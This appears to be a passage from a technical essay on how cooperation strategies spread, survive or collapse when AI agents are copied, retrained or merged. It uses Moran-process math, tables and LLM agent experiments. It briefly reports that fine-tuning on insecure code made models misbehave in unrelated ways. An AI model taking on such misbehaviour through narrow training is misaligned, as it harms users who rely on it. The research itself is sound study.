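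Kroumi's analysis also covers newcomers that earn exactly what the residents earn in every environment. In an infinite population, their share never changes, however much payoffs fluctuate. AllC agents earn the same as the TFT agents around them when no one makes mistakes, so in a finite fleet AllC can still spread by random drift, however prices change.

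## What happens when descendants are retrained or merged instead of copied exactly?

A firm that trains its agents to win more from each bargain may turn conditional cooperators into defectors more often than it turns defectors into conditional cooperators. If changes of type are rare, it is easy to calculate what such a bias does in the long run. Let μ(B→A) be the chance that retraining turns the copy of a B agent into an A, and μ(A→B) the chance of the opposite change. Then

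time at A / time at B = [μ(B→A) / μ(A→B)] × [ρ_A / ρ_B].

The first bracket is the bias of retraining, and the second is the ratio of takeover chances that selection produces.

When TFT plays AllD over ten rounds in a fleet of 100 agents with w = 0.0001, the payoff gaps add up to 730 points, so ρ_A/ρ_B is about 1.08. With unbiased retraining, the fleet is all TFT about 52% of the time. If retraining turns TFT into AllD twice as often as the reverse, the ratio of time spent all TFT to time spent all AllD falls to 0.54, and the fleet is all TFT only 35% of the time. TFT still has a barrier of one seventeenth and still passes both the one-third rule and the test for risk dominance, even though the fleet is all AllD nearly two thirds of the time.

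Selection in this fleet would have to be about ten times stronger, with w near 0.001, to cancel a twofold bias. The same bias hardly matters in the firm of twenty at w = 1, where the ratio of takeover chances is about 1,850.

The older models of long-run behaviour are much less sensitive to bias. In those models, leaving AllD takes about forty mistakes at once and leaving TFT about sixty, and as mistakes become very rare, this difference outweighs any fixed bias. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) point out that the ratio of mutation probabilities does matter when types spread by imitation, because a single mutation can be enough to move the population from one uniform state to another.

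With three types, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size. These are the long-run shares in the firm of twenty at w = 1, with ten rounds and rare mutation:

| Retraining | TFT | AllD | AllC |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| turns TFT into AllD twice as often | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| turns TFT into AllC twice as often | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| turns AllD into TFT twice as often | 78% | 14% | 8% |

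Extra defectors make no visible difference, because AllD almost never displaces TFT directly. Extra unconditional cooperators do more harm, because they allow AllD to invade. A firm that trained its agents to be more accommodating could therefore end up running more defectors.

### When many copies change type

These calculations assume that each new type either takes over or dies out before the next appears. *How small are small mutation rates?* finds that this is a good approximation if the chance that a copy is changed is below 1/(N ln N), except in games where each type does best against the other. The limit is about 1.7% for the firm of twenty and 0.014% for a fleet of 1,000. A firm that retrains every copy could easily exceed it.

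*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) proves a rule for which of two types is more common at any mutation rate. The proof relies on mutation being equally likely in both directions, so the rule doesn't cover retraining that turns one type into the other more often than the reverse.

Suppose retraining turns a share u of all TFT copies into AllD and never does the reverse. In a large fleet at w = 1, the share x of TFT can hold steady only where its advantage in being copied makes up for the copies it loses:

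(1−x)(17x−1) = u(9+21x).

Here 9+21x is TFT's average payoff and 17x−1 is its lead over AllD. If 10% of TFT copies turn into defectors, TFT settles at about 79% of the fleet. If just under 20% do, it settles at about 41%. If more than 20% do, the equation has no solution and TFT disappears. Weaker selection lowers the 20% limit to about 3% at w = 0.01 and 0.4% at w = 0.001. The invasion barrier is one seventeenth in all these cases, so it does not reveal that retraining can eliminate TFT.

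### Separating selection from the bias of rewriting

An operator who wants to use these formulas has to measure the bias, and the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how. In its neutral condition, the experimenters randomly chose which agents became parents and which were replaced, but kept the same rewriting instruction as in the two markets. Prompts therefore still varied and passed to descendants, but performance did not affect which agents were copied, so any consistent trend would have to come from the rewriting.

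Accuracy started at 37% or 38% and ended at 67% in the neutral condition, 94% in the market that fined wrong answers and 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The neutral rise was not statistically significant, but it affects how strong selection appears in each market. Compared with the starting level, accuracy rose 57 points in the first market and fell 27 in the second, so selection looks about twice as strong in the first. The order reverses if the neutral condition is the baseline, because the gain is then 27 points and the loss 57.

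The neutral condition is the better baseline, but it is imperfect. Only 0.74 agents per round were new in the accuracy market, compared with two in the neutral condition, so rewriting had less opportunity to change the market's prompts. Subtracting the full neutral rise therefore probably understates the effect of selection in the market.

The token-charging market also shows that selection can change a trait the market doesn't charge for. Average token use fell from 309 to 160 per question, and by the end, prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell too, because writing out the working uses tokens but prevents mistakes. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

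Conditional cooperation could disappear in the same way. A TFT agent has to read a record of its partner's last move, which uses tokens. If a firm selected for agents that were cheaper to run, prompts that skipped the record could spread, and agents with those prompts could only cooperate or defect regardless of what their partners had done. The agents in this experiment never interacted with one another, so it doesn't show whether that would happen.

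Pilgrim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways. A firm that retrained its agents on a narrow task might unintentionally change how they treat partners.

### A cooperation experiment without a neutral control

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied inheritance in a game where agents do interact. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds. In each round, one agent in each pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a partner directly. It could only base its decision on a short record of how the recipient and the recipient's earlier partners had treated others.

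After each generation, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores and were told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Each run lasted ten generations, used a single model, and was repeated five times.

Cooperation grew in three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, showed little consistent change with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five of GPT-4o's runs. In each model's best run, the share of holdings that agents gave away changed by an average of +4.35% per generation for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o. The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the other two began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that initial cooperation must exceed a threshold for cooperation to grow. Such a threshold would resemble an invasion barrier, although five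 runs are weak evidence for one.

Selection could have produced these trends, but so could the way each model rewrites advice. Let z be the average donation in one generation, s the average among its survivors and m the average among the new agents. If survivors keep donating as before, the average changes by

(s − z) + (m − s)/2.

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the bias of rewriting. If survivors were no more generous than the rest, but new agents gave 8 percentage points more than the survivors, the average would still rise by 4 points.

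Selection and biased mutation may both have played a part. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two for GPT-4o. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Vallinder and Hughes say they could not rule out a biased mutation, and propose testing new agents against a fixed set of partners. Choosing survivors at random would also test for this. The shorter conference version (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) mentions Claude's generous start and the survival of generous agents, but not the possible bias.

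Any such bias may change when a firm switches models. In Zúñiga Bolívar's May 2026 study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative of three in the donation game. The games differ, so this is only weak evidence of a change between model generations. The same instruction can also produce different behaviour in different models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Gemini's strategies for a "collective" assistant were less cooperative than those of Claude and GPT in all three games.

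The language of the prompts might also matter. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* tested 50 GPT-4o agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma over 100 generations, with strategies written as prompts that were copied and mutated. Cooperation survived in English, French and Hindi, but the Hindi populations drifted towards defection. The drift could come from how the model rewrites Hindi prompts, how it follows them, or both.

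*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares populations that inherit in different ways. Its simple rule-based agents copy numerical parameters from higher earners, with small mutations. Its language-model agents instead propose norms in words, vote on them and receive the winning norm as guidance for the next round. What persists among them then depends partly on the model's own tendencies and on how closely it follows the norm, and the Moran formula includes neither factor.

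### Retraining on a parent's output

Retraining can eliminate behaviours by chance, even when nothing favours one behaviour over another. In Gilestro's minimal model, a parent is a list of behaviours, each with a probability. The child's training set is n random samples of the parent's output, and the child's probabilities are the frequencies in that set. This is the Wright–Fisher process without selection. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random samples differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. A behaviour missing from one training set cannot reappear in later generations.

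The "population" in this model is the training set, not the group of agents. If a firm retrains each of its twenty agents on 5,000 transcripts, the training set size n is 5,000 and the number of agents N is still 20. But the model can help estimate how often retraining changes an agent's type, and in which direction.

Retraining could turn TFT into AllC. The two differ only in how they respond to defection, and few transcripts from a cooperative firm contain a defection. If one in 1,000 does, a training set of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing none. A child trained only on such a set would have no example of retaliation and might cooperate with everyone. This shift from TFT to AllC is the bias that hurt TFT most in the firm of twenty. The risk is probably smaller for a real agent than in the minimal model, because a real agent starts from a pretrained model and may already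 be able to retaliate.

Adding verified real data to each generation slows the loss, and the number of real examples matters more than their proportion. When real examples are a small minority, m of them per generation preserve a fraction 2m/(2m+1) of the source's diversity. Ten examples preserve 95%, whether the training set has 200 items or two million. Rare behaviours need more real examples. If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000, a generation needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

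Choosing examples that contain the behaviour takes far less data. In one of Gilestro's simulations, using a fixed amount of real data on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over ten topics preserved 7%. A firm could make sure that every training set includes some transcripts in which a partner defects and the agent retaliates.

Trained networks can add bias in opposite directions. Small sequence-generating networks smoothed their parent's distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen. An image-generating network sharpened its parent's distribution, making common items even more common. Gilestro reproduced the smoothing by adding mutation towards a default, and the sharpening by exaggerating differences in probability.

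Sharpening would be bad for generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection only occasionally. Suppose each retraining raises the odds of forgiveness to the power 1.25. A forgiveness rate of 10% then falls to 6%, 3% and 1.3% over three generations, and the agent plays almost like ordinary tit-for-tat, which copes poorly with accidental defections.

### Merging two agents

Merging builds one model from the weights of several, most simply by averaging them. Whether conditional cooperation survives depends on whether the child inherits one parent's rule intact or a mixture of both parents' rules. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same issue against Darwin in 1867. He argued that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve the effect of a rare useful variant until selection had nothing left to favour. Mendel's discovery that genes are inherited intact answered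 his objection.

Suppose a firm merges a TFT agent with an AllD agent and the child's behaviour is an exact average. It then cooperates half the time in the first round, half the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Over ten rounds, its payoffs are:

| Type | Against its own kind | Against AllD | AllD's payoff against it | Barrier x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 14 | 0.06 |
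| Half TFT, half AllD | 12.7 | 9.5 | 12 | 0.43 |

The merged agent loses less to defectors than TFT does, but two such agents soon provoke each other into permanent defection. The barrier rises from 0.06 to 0.43, so weak selection no longer favours a lone newcomer. The merged agent is a much worse conditional cooperator than one might expect from an even mix of its parents' rules.

Merging real networks doesn't exactly average their behaviour, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Gilestro's experiments suggest that a merged model can do worse than either parent when the parents follow conflicting conventions. Pairs of language models learned opposite ways of answering the same ambiguous questions. Over three training runs, their merged children scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on those questions, while either parent scored 0.23 to 0.25. Merging was harmless when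 the parents had learned unrelated skills, even after long separate training. TFT and AllD conflict in this sense because they respond differently to a cooperating partner, while TFT and AllC conflict only over how to treat a defector.

Merging models with compatible skills can produce one better than any of its parents, much as sexual reproduction can bring together useful mutations from separate lines. Gilestro merged three specialists built on a small language model, and the merged model scored 0.65 on all their tasks combined, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging the specialists only matched the best one, at 0.41, while keeping them separate and routing each question to the right one scored 0.50. Routing would also preserve each agent's rule for treating partners, provided that the firm always sends the same kind of bargain to the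 same specialist.

Repeated merging can also reduce accuracy. Three lineages of language models learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lineages that always merged with a contemporary fell from an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.27, while lineages that never merged reached 0.80. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier finished at 0.66, and those that could skip a merge when the unchanged parent scored higher finished at 0.79.

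Conflicting conventions explain part of the damage from each merge but not the timing of the collapse, which stayed the same whether the conflict was introduced earlier or later. These scores all measure task accuracy, so they are not direct evidence about cooperation.

A firm can check whether two models conflict before merging them. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of test questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging. The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable correlation with the damage. For bargaining agents, the test questions should include what to do when a partner has just defected.

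### Does the one-third rule survive two parents?

If the child inherits its whole rule for treating partners from one of two parents, the rule survives unchanged. Suppose the firm picks both parents in proportion to fitness and then picks at random which parent's rule the child receives. The chance that the child plays TFT is the same as with one parent, so every formula for the Moran process still applies.

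The threshold can change if agents are diploid, meaning that each carries two rules, one from each parent, as animals carry two copies of most genes. An agent with two A rules plays strategy A, and an agent with two B rules plays B. If an agent has one of each, the dominant rule determines its strategy.

Hashimoto and Aihara, in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary game dynamics in finite diploid populations*, derive the thresholds for large populations under weak selection. The integral that replaced the one-third rule for payoffs that depend on the whole population gives the same thresholds if p is the share of A genes and the weight remains 1−p.

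If A is recessive, only agents with two A genes play A, so the share playing A is p². An A gene makes a difference only when its partner gene is also an A, which happens with probability p. Selection therefore favours the newcomer if

∫₀¹ (1−p) p (p² − x*) dp > 0,

which gives x* < 3/10. If A is dominant, a single A gene is enough, so the share playing A is 1−(1−p)². The gene then makes a difference only when its partner gene is a B, with probability 1−p. The condition becomes

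∫₀¹ (1−p)² [1 − (1−p)² − x*] dp > 0,

which gives x* < 2/5. If agents with one gene of each kind play A half the time, the threshold is one third again.

These differences are small for TFT. Against AllD in a large population, TFT needs more than 3.17 rounds on average if its gene is recessive and more than 2.75 if it is dominant, compared with 3 in the ordinary case. Hashimoto and Aihara also find that dominance does not affect which type takes over the other more easily. That still depends on whether the barrier is below one half.

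A merged model has one set of weights and gives one answer at a time, so it is not diploid. An agent that kept two adapters, one from each parent, with one overriding the other, would be closer to a diploid organism.

The results also change if siblings mainly play each other. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* finds that the Prisoner's Dilemma between diploid full siblings can end with only cooperators, only defectors, a stable mixture of both, or an outcome that depends on the starting shares of each. The result depends on both the payoffs and how genes translate into behaviour. Agents descended from the same two parents and assigned to one team would be in a similar position.

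### Learning that descendants inherit

Retraining can also be deliberate, with every generation passing on what it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this with selection alone. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action leads to offspring. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The environment then changes, raising one action's success rate from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

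Lo and Zhao measure how many generations a population needs to remove 99% of the growth it loses by behaving wrongly:

| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours (Darwinian) | 145 |
| Selection plus inherited learning (Lamarckian) | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation (agent-directed) | 6.2 |
| The same, with the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

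Selection is slow because the better-adapted lineage starts out rare. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. With inherited learning, everyone else closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread and would adapt even if no one started with that behaviour.

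In this model, individuals don't play a game with each other, so the best behaviour has the same advantage however few have it. A rare conditional cooperator such as TFT must instead become common enough to pass its invasion barrier before selection favours it, and more time alone doesn't remove that barrier.

Retraining can lift a strategy over its invasion barrier, the share of the population it needs before selection favors it. TFT's barrier among defectors is one seventeenth, so if a developer turns 10% of defectors into TFT agents in each round of training, TFT passes it after the first round. Retraining has the opposite effect if each agent learns from its own earnings. An agent that tries both strategies among defectors earns 9 points with TFT and 10 with AllD, so it keeps defecting. The more variants it tries, the more likely it is to include AllD and reject TFT. Under the Moran process,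 a lone TFT agent has some chance of spreading by luck.

A developer could avoid this by testing several copies of each variant together. In the firm of twenty, a developer who tested three copies of TFT together would favour it, but one who tested a single copy would reject it.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Learning and search then bring the agents to that target quickly, especially when there are more variants. Selection can still correct the mistake, because a lineage with the right behaviour keeps growing slightly faster in the real environment. If the right mix is 60% and the evaluator's target is 58%, the remaining loss in growth halves only about every 420 generations. The correction also requires some agents that the evaluator never retrained, because if a firm trains its whole fleet towards the same mistaken target, no better lineage is left to spread.

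## What happens when retraining produces strategies outside the original set?

So far, retraining has only turned one listed type into another, such as TFT into AllC. A language model that rewrites prompts could also produce unlisted types, such as an agent that forgives every third defection or one that cheats only on large deals. Any result of the form "TFT prevails over AllD" is then provisional, because the next newcomer may be a type that the calculation didn't include. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that modellers typically pick the strategies by hand, and that their choice can change the outcome considerably.

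One remedy is to admit every strategy up to a given level of complexity.

### Reactive and memory-one strategies

A reactive strategy responds only to the partner's last move. We can write it as (p, q), where p is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. AllD is (0, 0), AllC is (1, 1) and TFT is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q between 0 and 1.

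A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last move. It needs four numbers, one for each of these cases in theGAP last round: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, and both defected. In that order, WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1). Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, is (1, 0, 0, 0).

Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, let a finite population explore all reactive strategies:

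1. Fill the population with one strategy.
2. Draw a newcomer at random from the whole set.
3. Calculate its fixation probability, and let it take over with that probability.
4. Repeat with whichever strategy now fills the population.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) removed particular strategies to see what difference each made. Tit-for-tat (TFT) was only a weak catalyst for cooperation, whereas always cooperating (AllC) was a strong catalyst for defection. They also found that the population in this process cycles indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

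Step 2 is a strong assumption because it allows a newcomer to be completely unlike the residents. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* contrasts this with adaptive dynamics, an older method in which every newcomer is almost identical to the residents. Rewriting a prompt from scratch resembles step 2, and light fine-tuning resembles adaptive dynamics.

Seung Ki Baek and colleagues compared four strategy sets in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016). Their populations had 100 players, games without a last round, a 1% chance of error in each move, and rare mutation. Cooperating cost the player c and gave the partner a benefit of 1. This is what prevailed:

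| Strategies available | Cooperation cheap | Cooperation costly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reactive, no randomising | AllD | AllD |
| 16 memory-one, no randomising | WSLS (26.0%; AllD 10.9%) | AllD (26.6%; WSLS 7.8%) |
| all reactive | generous strategies and near-defectors | near-defectors |
| all memory-one | strategies close to WSLS | strategies that defect against their own kind |

The first set consists of AllD, AllC, TFT and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. In Baek and colleagues' example, the population is all AllD 61.9% of the time, so at most about 38% of moves can be cooperative. In the larger set of sixteen memory-one strategies, when cooperating reduces the cooperator's payoff only slightly, every other strategy is less likely than a neutral mutant to take over a WSLS population, while three strategies can invade AllD. If selection is also strong, the population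 is all WSLS almost all the time.

Under weak selection, the most favoured reactive strategy is generous only if the cost of cooperation, c, is below about 0.25. Among memory-one strategies, a version of win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is the most favoured up to a c of about 0.45. If c is 0.35, whether a fleet ends up cooperative could therefore depend on whether its agents keep track of their own last move.

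### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the long-run payoff of the strategy (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by twice as much as its partner's does. Against AllC, it averages 3.5 points per round and AllC averages 2.25. The partner can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the strategy's payoff twice as fast.

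A generous strategy reverses the arrangement. The strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as its partner does, so it never earns more than its partner unless the partner earns over 3. In an endless game without errors, the points per round are:

| Type | against extortioner | against generous type | against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
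| Generous type | 1.67 | 3 | 0.78 |

The extortioner beats the generous type whenever the two meet. Whether it also spreads depends on the size of the population. Putting these payoffs into the finite-population formulas, the generous type's lead over the extortioner is

(2N − 6) / [3(N − 1)]

points per round, and it is the same however many agents of each type there are. The lead is negative with two agents and zero with three. With four or more it is positive, so selection favours the generous type at any intensity. Two extortioners earn only 1 point each from one another, and in a larger population that matters more than winning individual matches.

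Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, review the later literature, including a 2013 paper by Stewart and Plotkin. They also report that extortion is unstable in evolving populations and that generous strategies do better in the long run. A firm that tests new agents in head-to-head matches is effectively testing them in a population of two. It would pick the extortioner, which would then decline in a fleet of twenty.

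Extortioners can nevertheless help cooperation start. Among defectors, an extortioner earns 1 point per round, the same as they do, so it can spread by drift. A generous newcomer earns too little to spread among pure defectors, but it earns more than the residents once over a quarter of them are extortioners.

### Indirect invasion

Matthijs van Veelen calls this kind of route an indirect invasion. A neutral strategy drifts in and allows a third strategy to invade that could not have invaded the original population. The same process runs in the other direction when AllC drifts into a TFT population and lets AllD back in.

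In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Julián García and van Veelen give an example that leads from defection to cooperation. With ten rounds and the usual payoffs, it works like this:

1. Everyone plays AllD and earns 10 points per game.
2. Suspicious tit-for-tat appears. It defects first and then copies its partner, so among defectors and its own kind it only ever defects. It also earns 10 and can spread by drift.
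3. A third type appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It earns 8 against AllD but 27 against suspicious tit-for-tat, which responds to cooperation. Once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up more than about 11% of a large population, the third type earns more than the defectors.

Ordinary TFT can use the same opening, since it earns 25 points against suspicious tit-for-tat. Among 10,000 defectors at w = 1, a lone TFT agent has almost no chance of taking over. But a lone suspicious tit-for-tat agent takes over by drift once in 10,000 trials, and a TFT agent that arrives afterwards has about a 60% chance of taking over. Large fleets of defectors are therefore far less secure than they appear in a calculation that includes only TFT and AllD.

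García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that no strategy can block every such path if the game is likely enough to continue and all strategies are possible. When everyone in a population follows the same strategy, some situations never come up, and a variant that differs only in those situations earns the same as everyone else. From any equilibrium, some sequence of these variants allows a new strategy with an advantage to invade.

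To see whether populations take these paths, they simulated a Wright–Fisher process in which strategies were finite state machines of any size. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change a move or redirect a transition. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, games lasted four rounds on average, and one copy in 10,000 mutated. Populations cycled between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500, indirect invasions made up over 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

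Other ways of representing strategies produce cycles too. Axelrod's 1987 simulations used tables listing a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations allowed a memory of up to five moves and included mistakes. David Fogel's small state machines evolved cooperation in 1993, but García and van Veelen note that his runs were too short to show whether it would collapse.

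Mistakes weaken the argument somewhat, because they create situations that would otherwise never arise and so reveal differences between variants. This is why WSLS can hold out against all fifteen rivals in the set studied by Baek and colleagues. Mistakes protect WSLS less when strategies can randomise, because variants very close to it then do only slightly worse and can still spread by chance.

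André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, also objects that the large number of equilibria comes from allowing arbitrary strategies, and that a preference for simpler ones could reduce it. But this preference can also hurt cooperation. In a population where nobody defects, agents never use their ability to retaliate, and an agent that drops it for simplicity becomes AllC.

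### Mutation or intelligence?

García and van Veelen conclude that how agents explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are. Their case is strong on whether cycles occur, since their proof covers strategies of any complexity. The cycles also do not require a particular pattern of mutation, as any one of the six possible one-way mutations among AllD, AllC and TFT can by itself produce the permanent oscillations that Toupo and colleagues found.

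Memory does clearly affect how much a population cooperates on average. Baek and colleagues drew newcomers in the same way for reactive and memory-one strategies, yet the memory-one strategies supported cooperation when the cost of cooperating was much higher. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* cites Stewart and Plotkin's finding that, as memory lengthens, robust cooperative strategies come to fill a larger share of the strategy space than robust defecting ones. But more memory doesn't always benefit the player that has it. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) found that players restricted to a smaller set of strategies can do better than players with a larger one.

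The way mutations are drawn also affects cooperation. Baek and colleagues normally drew each of a newcomer's four probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. When they instead drew values mostly near 0 or 1, cooperation rose only slightly with a 1% error rate, but dramatically with a 0.01% error rate and intermediate costs.

Their oddest result shows how much can depend on which new strategies appear. At intermediate costs, the memory-one strategy most favoured under weak selection is (0, 1, 0, 0), which cooperates only after its partner has exploited it. AllD could easily invade a population playing this strategy, but exact AllD practically never appears when new strategies are drawn from a continuous range. Against nearly every other strategy, (0, 1, 0, 0) behaves as AllD would, while sometimes cooperating with copies of itself. If retraining often produced agents that always defect, this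 strategy would not last.

Frequent mutation disadvantaged TFT when it competed with AllC and AllD under weak selection, but mutation can help cooperation when many more strategies are possible. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) simulated much larger strategy sets and found that intermediate mutation rates can sustain high cooperation even when the benefit is barely above the cost, because the constant supply of different strategies destabilises populations of defectors.

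### Strategies found by training

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used algorithms to train strategies built from lookup tables, state machines and small neural networks against a library of more than 170 opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The eleven highest scorers were all trained strategies. The best averaged 2.955 points per round, almost the 3 points each player gets from constant mutual cooperation.

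The top strategies never defected first but quickly learned to retaliate. They lost or drew most of their matches. The best scorer outscored its opponent in about 48 of 175 matches, while AllD did so in 162 and one extortioner in 151. Neither AllD nor any extortioner was among the fifteen highest scorers.

These strategies were dominant only against that library, and they had met most of it in training. When 5% of moves went wrong, a strategy designed by hand to cope with noise came first. A search limited to deterministic rules that look back one round produced Grim, which performs well without mistakes, but two Grim players end up defecting against each other once either makes one. The training goal also mattered, since strategies trained to take over a population developed handshakes.

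Li and colleagues combined learning with selection in 2026. Their agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation, and selection then spread the successful ones. In a population of 100 with 2% noise and 5% mutation, 61% of agents used strategies based on the previous two rounds, and 81% of all moves were cooperative. Cooperation survived noise of up to about 15%. But the experiments tested only three of the 65,536 possible two-round rules, so the choice of competitors may have affected this result too.

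The three rules took over a population of defectors in every trial, which Li and colleagues describe as ten times the neutral rate. For a single newcomer in a population of 100, that success rate would be a hundred times the neutral rate. The newcomers therefore seem to have started as about a tenth of the population. That share can be enough to put a conditional cooperator above the invasion barrier from the start.

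### Learning without copying

Agents can also invent strategies without copying, by adjusting their own behaviour. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random reactive strategies and repeatedly changed p and q in whichever direction most increased their own payoff. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended at AllD. When learning rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ended at generous tit-for-tat.

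A partner's reciprocity, r = p − q, is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One more unit of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises it by br through the partner's response, so cooperating more benefits the agent only if r is above c/b, here one half. In a random population r averages zero, so all the agents become less forgiving until q is close to zero for each of them.

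The outcome then depends on how many agents still have a high p. Two agents with a high p can sustain long runs of cooperation, so they influence each other strongly. For an agent with p = 0.9, a partner with p = 0.9 pulls towards cooperation about forty times as hard as a partner with p = 0.1 pulls away from it. Slow learners still have a high p at this stage because they have changed least. If there are enough of them, they draw the rest towards TFT. Forgiveness then rises until q is about 1 − c/b, beyond which partners would gain by defecting.

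A firm that updated all its agents at the same rate could therefore lose the reciprocators that a staggered schedule would have kept. The model is far from real retraining, though, because its agents calculate exactly which change would most increase their payoff against the whole population.

### Language models as a source of newcomers

When a language model writes the new strategies, its instructions help determine which mutations occur. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolved programs for a capture-the-flag game by having a model rewrite them. Each full rewrite used one of five instructions, chosen at random. One asked for a completely different algorithm, and another asked only for new constants and thresholds. By changing how often each instruction was used, an operator could shift the mutations toward strategies very different from the existing ones, as in Imhof and Nowak's process,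 or toward near-copies, as in adaptive dynamics.

The model's own biases also matter. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) isolates them by having models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection, much as Pilgrim and colleagues did with prompts in their neutral condition. If a model tends to produce a particular strategy, a population may keep returning to it for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

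Language models can also choose each move themselves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments, most of them against classic strategies, and collected almost 32,000 decisions. One tournament added an agent that played at random in every phase to keep the population from settling. Such an agent can't look for weaknesses in the resident strategies, whereas a newly written strategy might.

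### Predicting properties instead of winners

When retraining can add new strategies, a forecast that names the winner can easily fail even if nothing important changes. Suppose retraining adds Grim to the firm of twenty, which already has TFT, AllD and AllC, at w = 1 with ten rounds and no mistakes. Grim earns exactly what TFT earns against every type present, but TFT's long-run share falls from 68% to 40% because Grim takes some of its places. The two retaliators together hold 79%, and AllD falls from 25% to 13%, partly because retaliators are now half of the types instead of a third. It is still correct to forecast that the firm will mostly run agents that cooperate first and retaliate, but TFT alone no longer has a majority.

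Some of these properties can be measured without knowing the competitors. A firm could estimate r from its records by comparing how often agents cooperate after a partner kept a bargain and after a partner broke one. If the benefit is three times the cost, partners gain from cooperating when r is above one third. An agent that always answers cooperation with cooperation can then forgive up to two thirds of defections before it becomes worth exploiting. A type's earnings against its own kind are also informative, because extortioners do badly on that measure in any population of four or more.

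Average cooperation is harder to forecast because it depends on which new strategies retraining produces. To sample them, a firm could retrain copies without selecting among them, play each variant against the current agents, and use those variants in Imhof and Nowak's process instead of uniform random draws. Averaging cooperation over thousands of simulated replacements would estimate how much of the time the fleet cooperates, even if the firm couldn't predict which strategy the fleet will be using on a given date.
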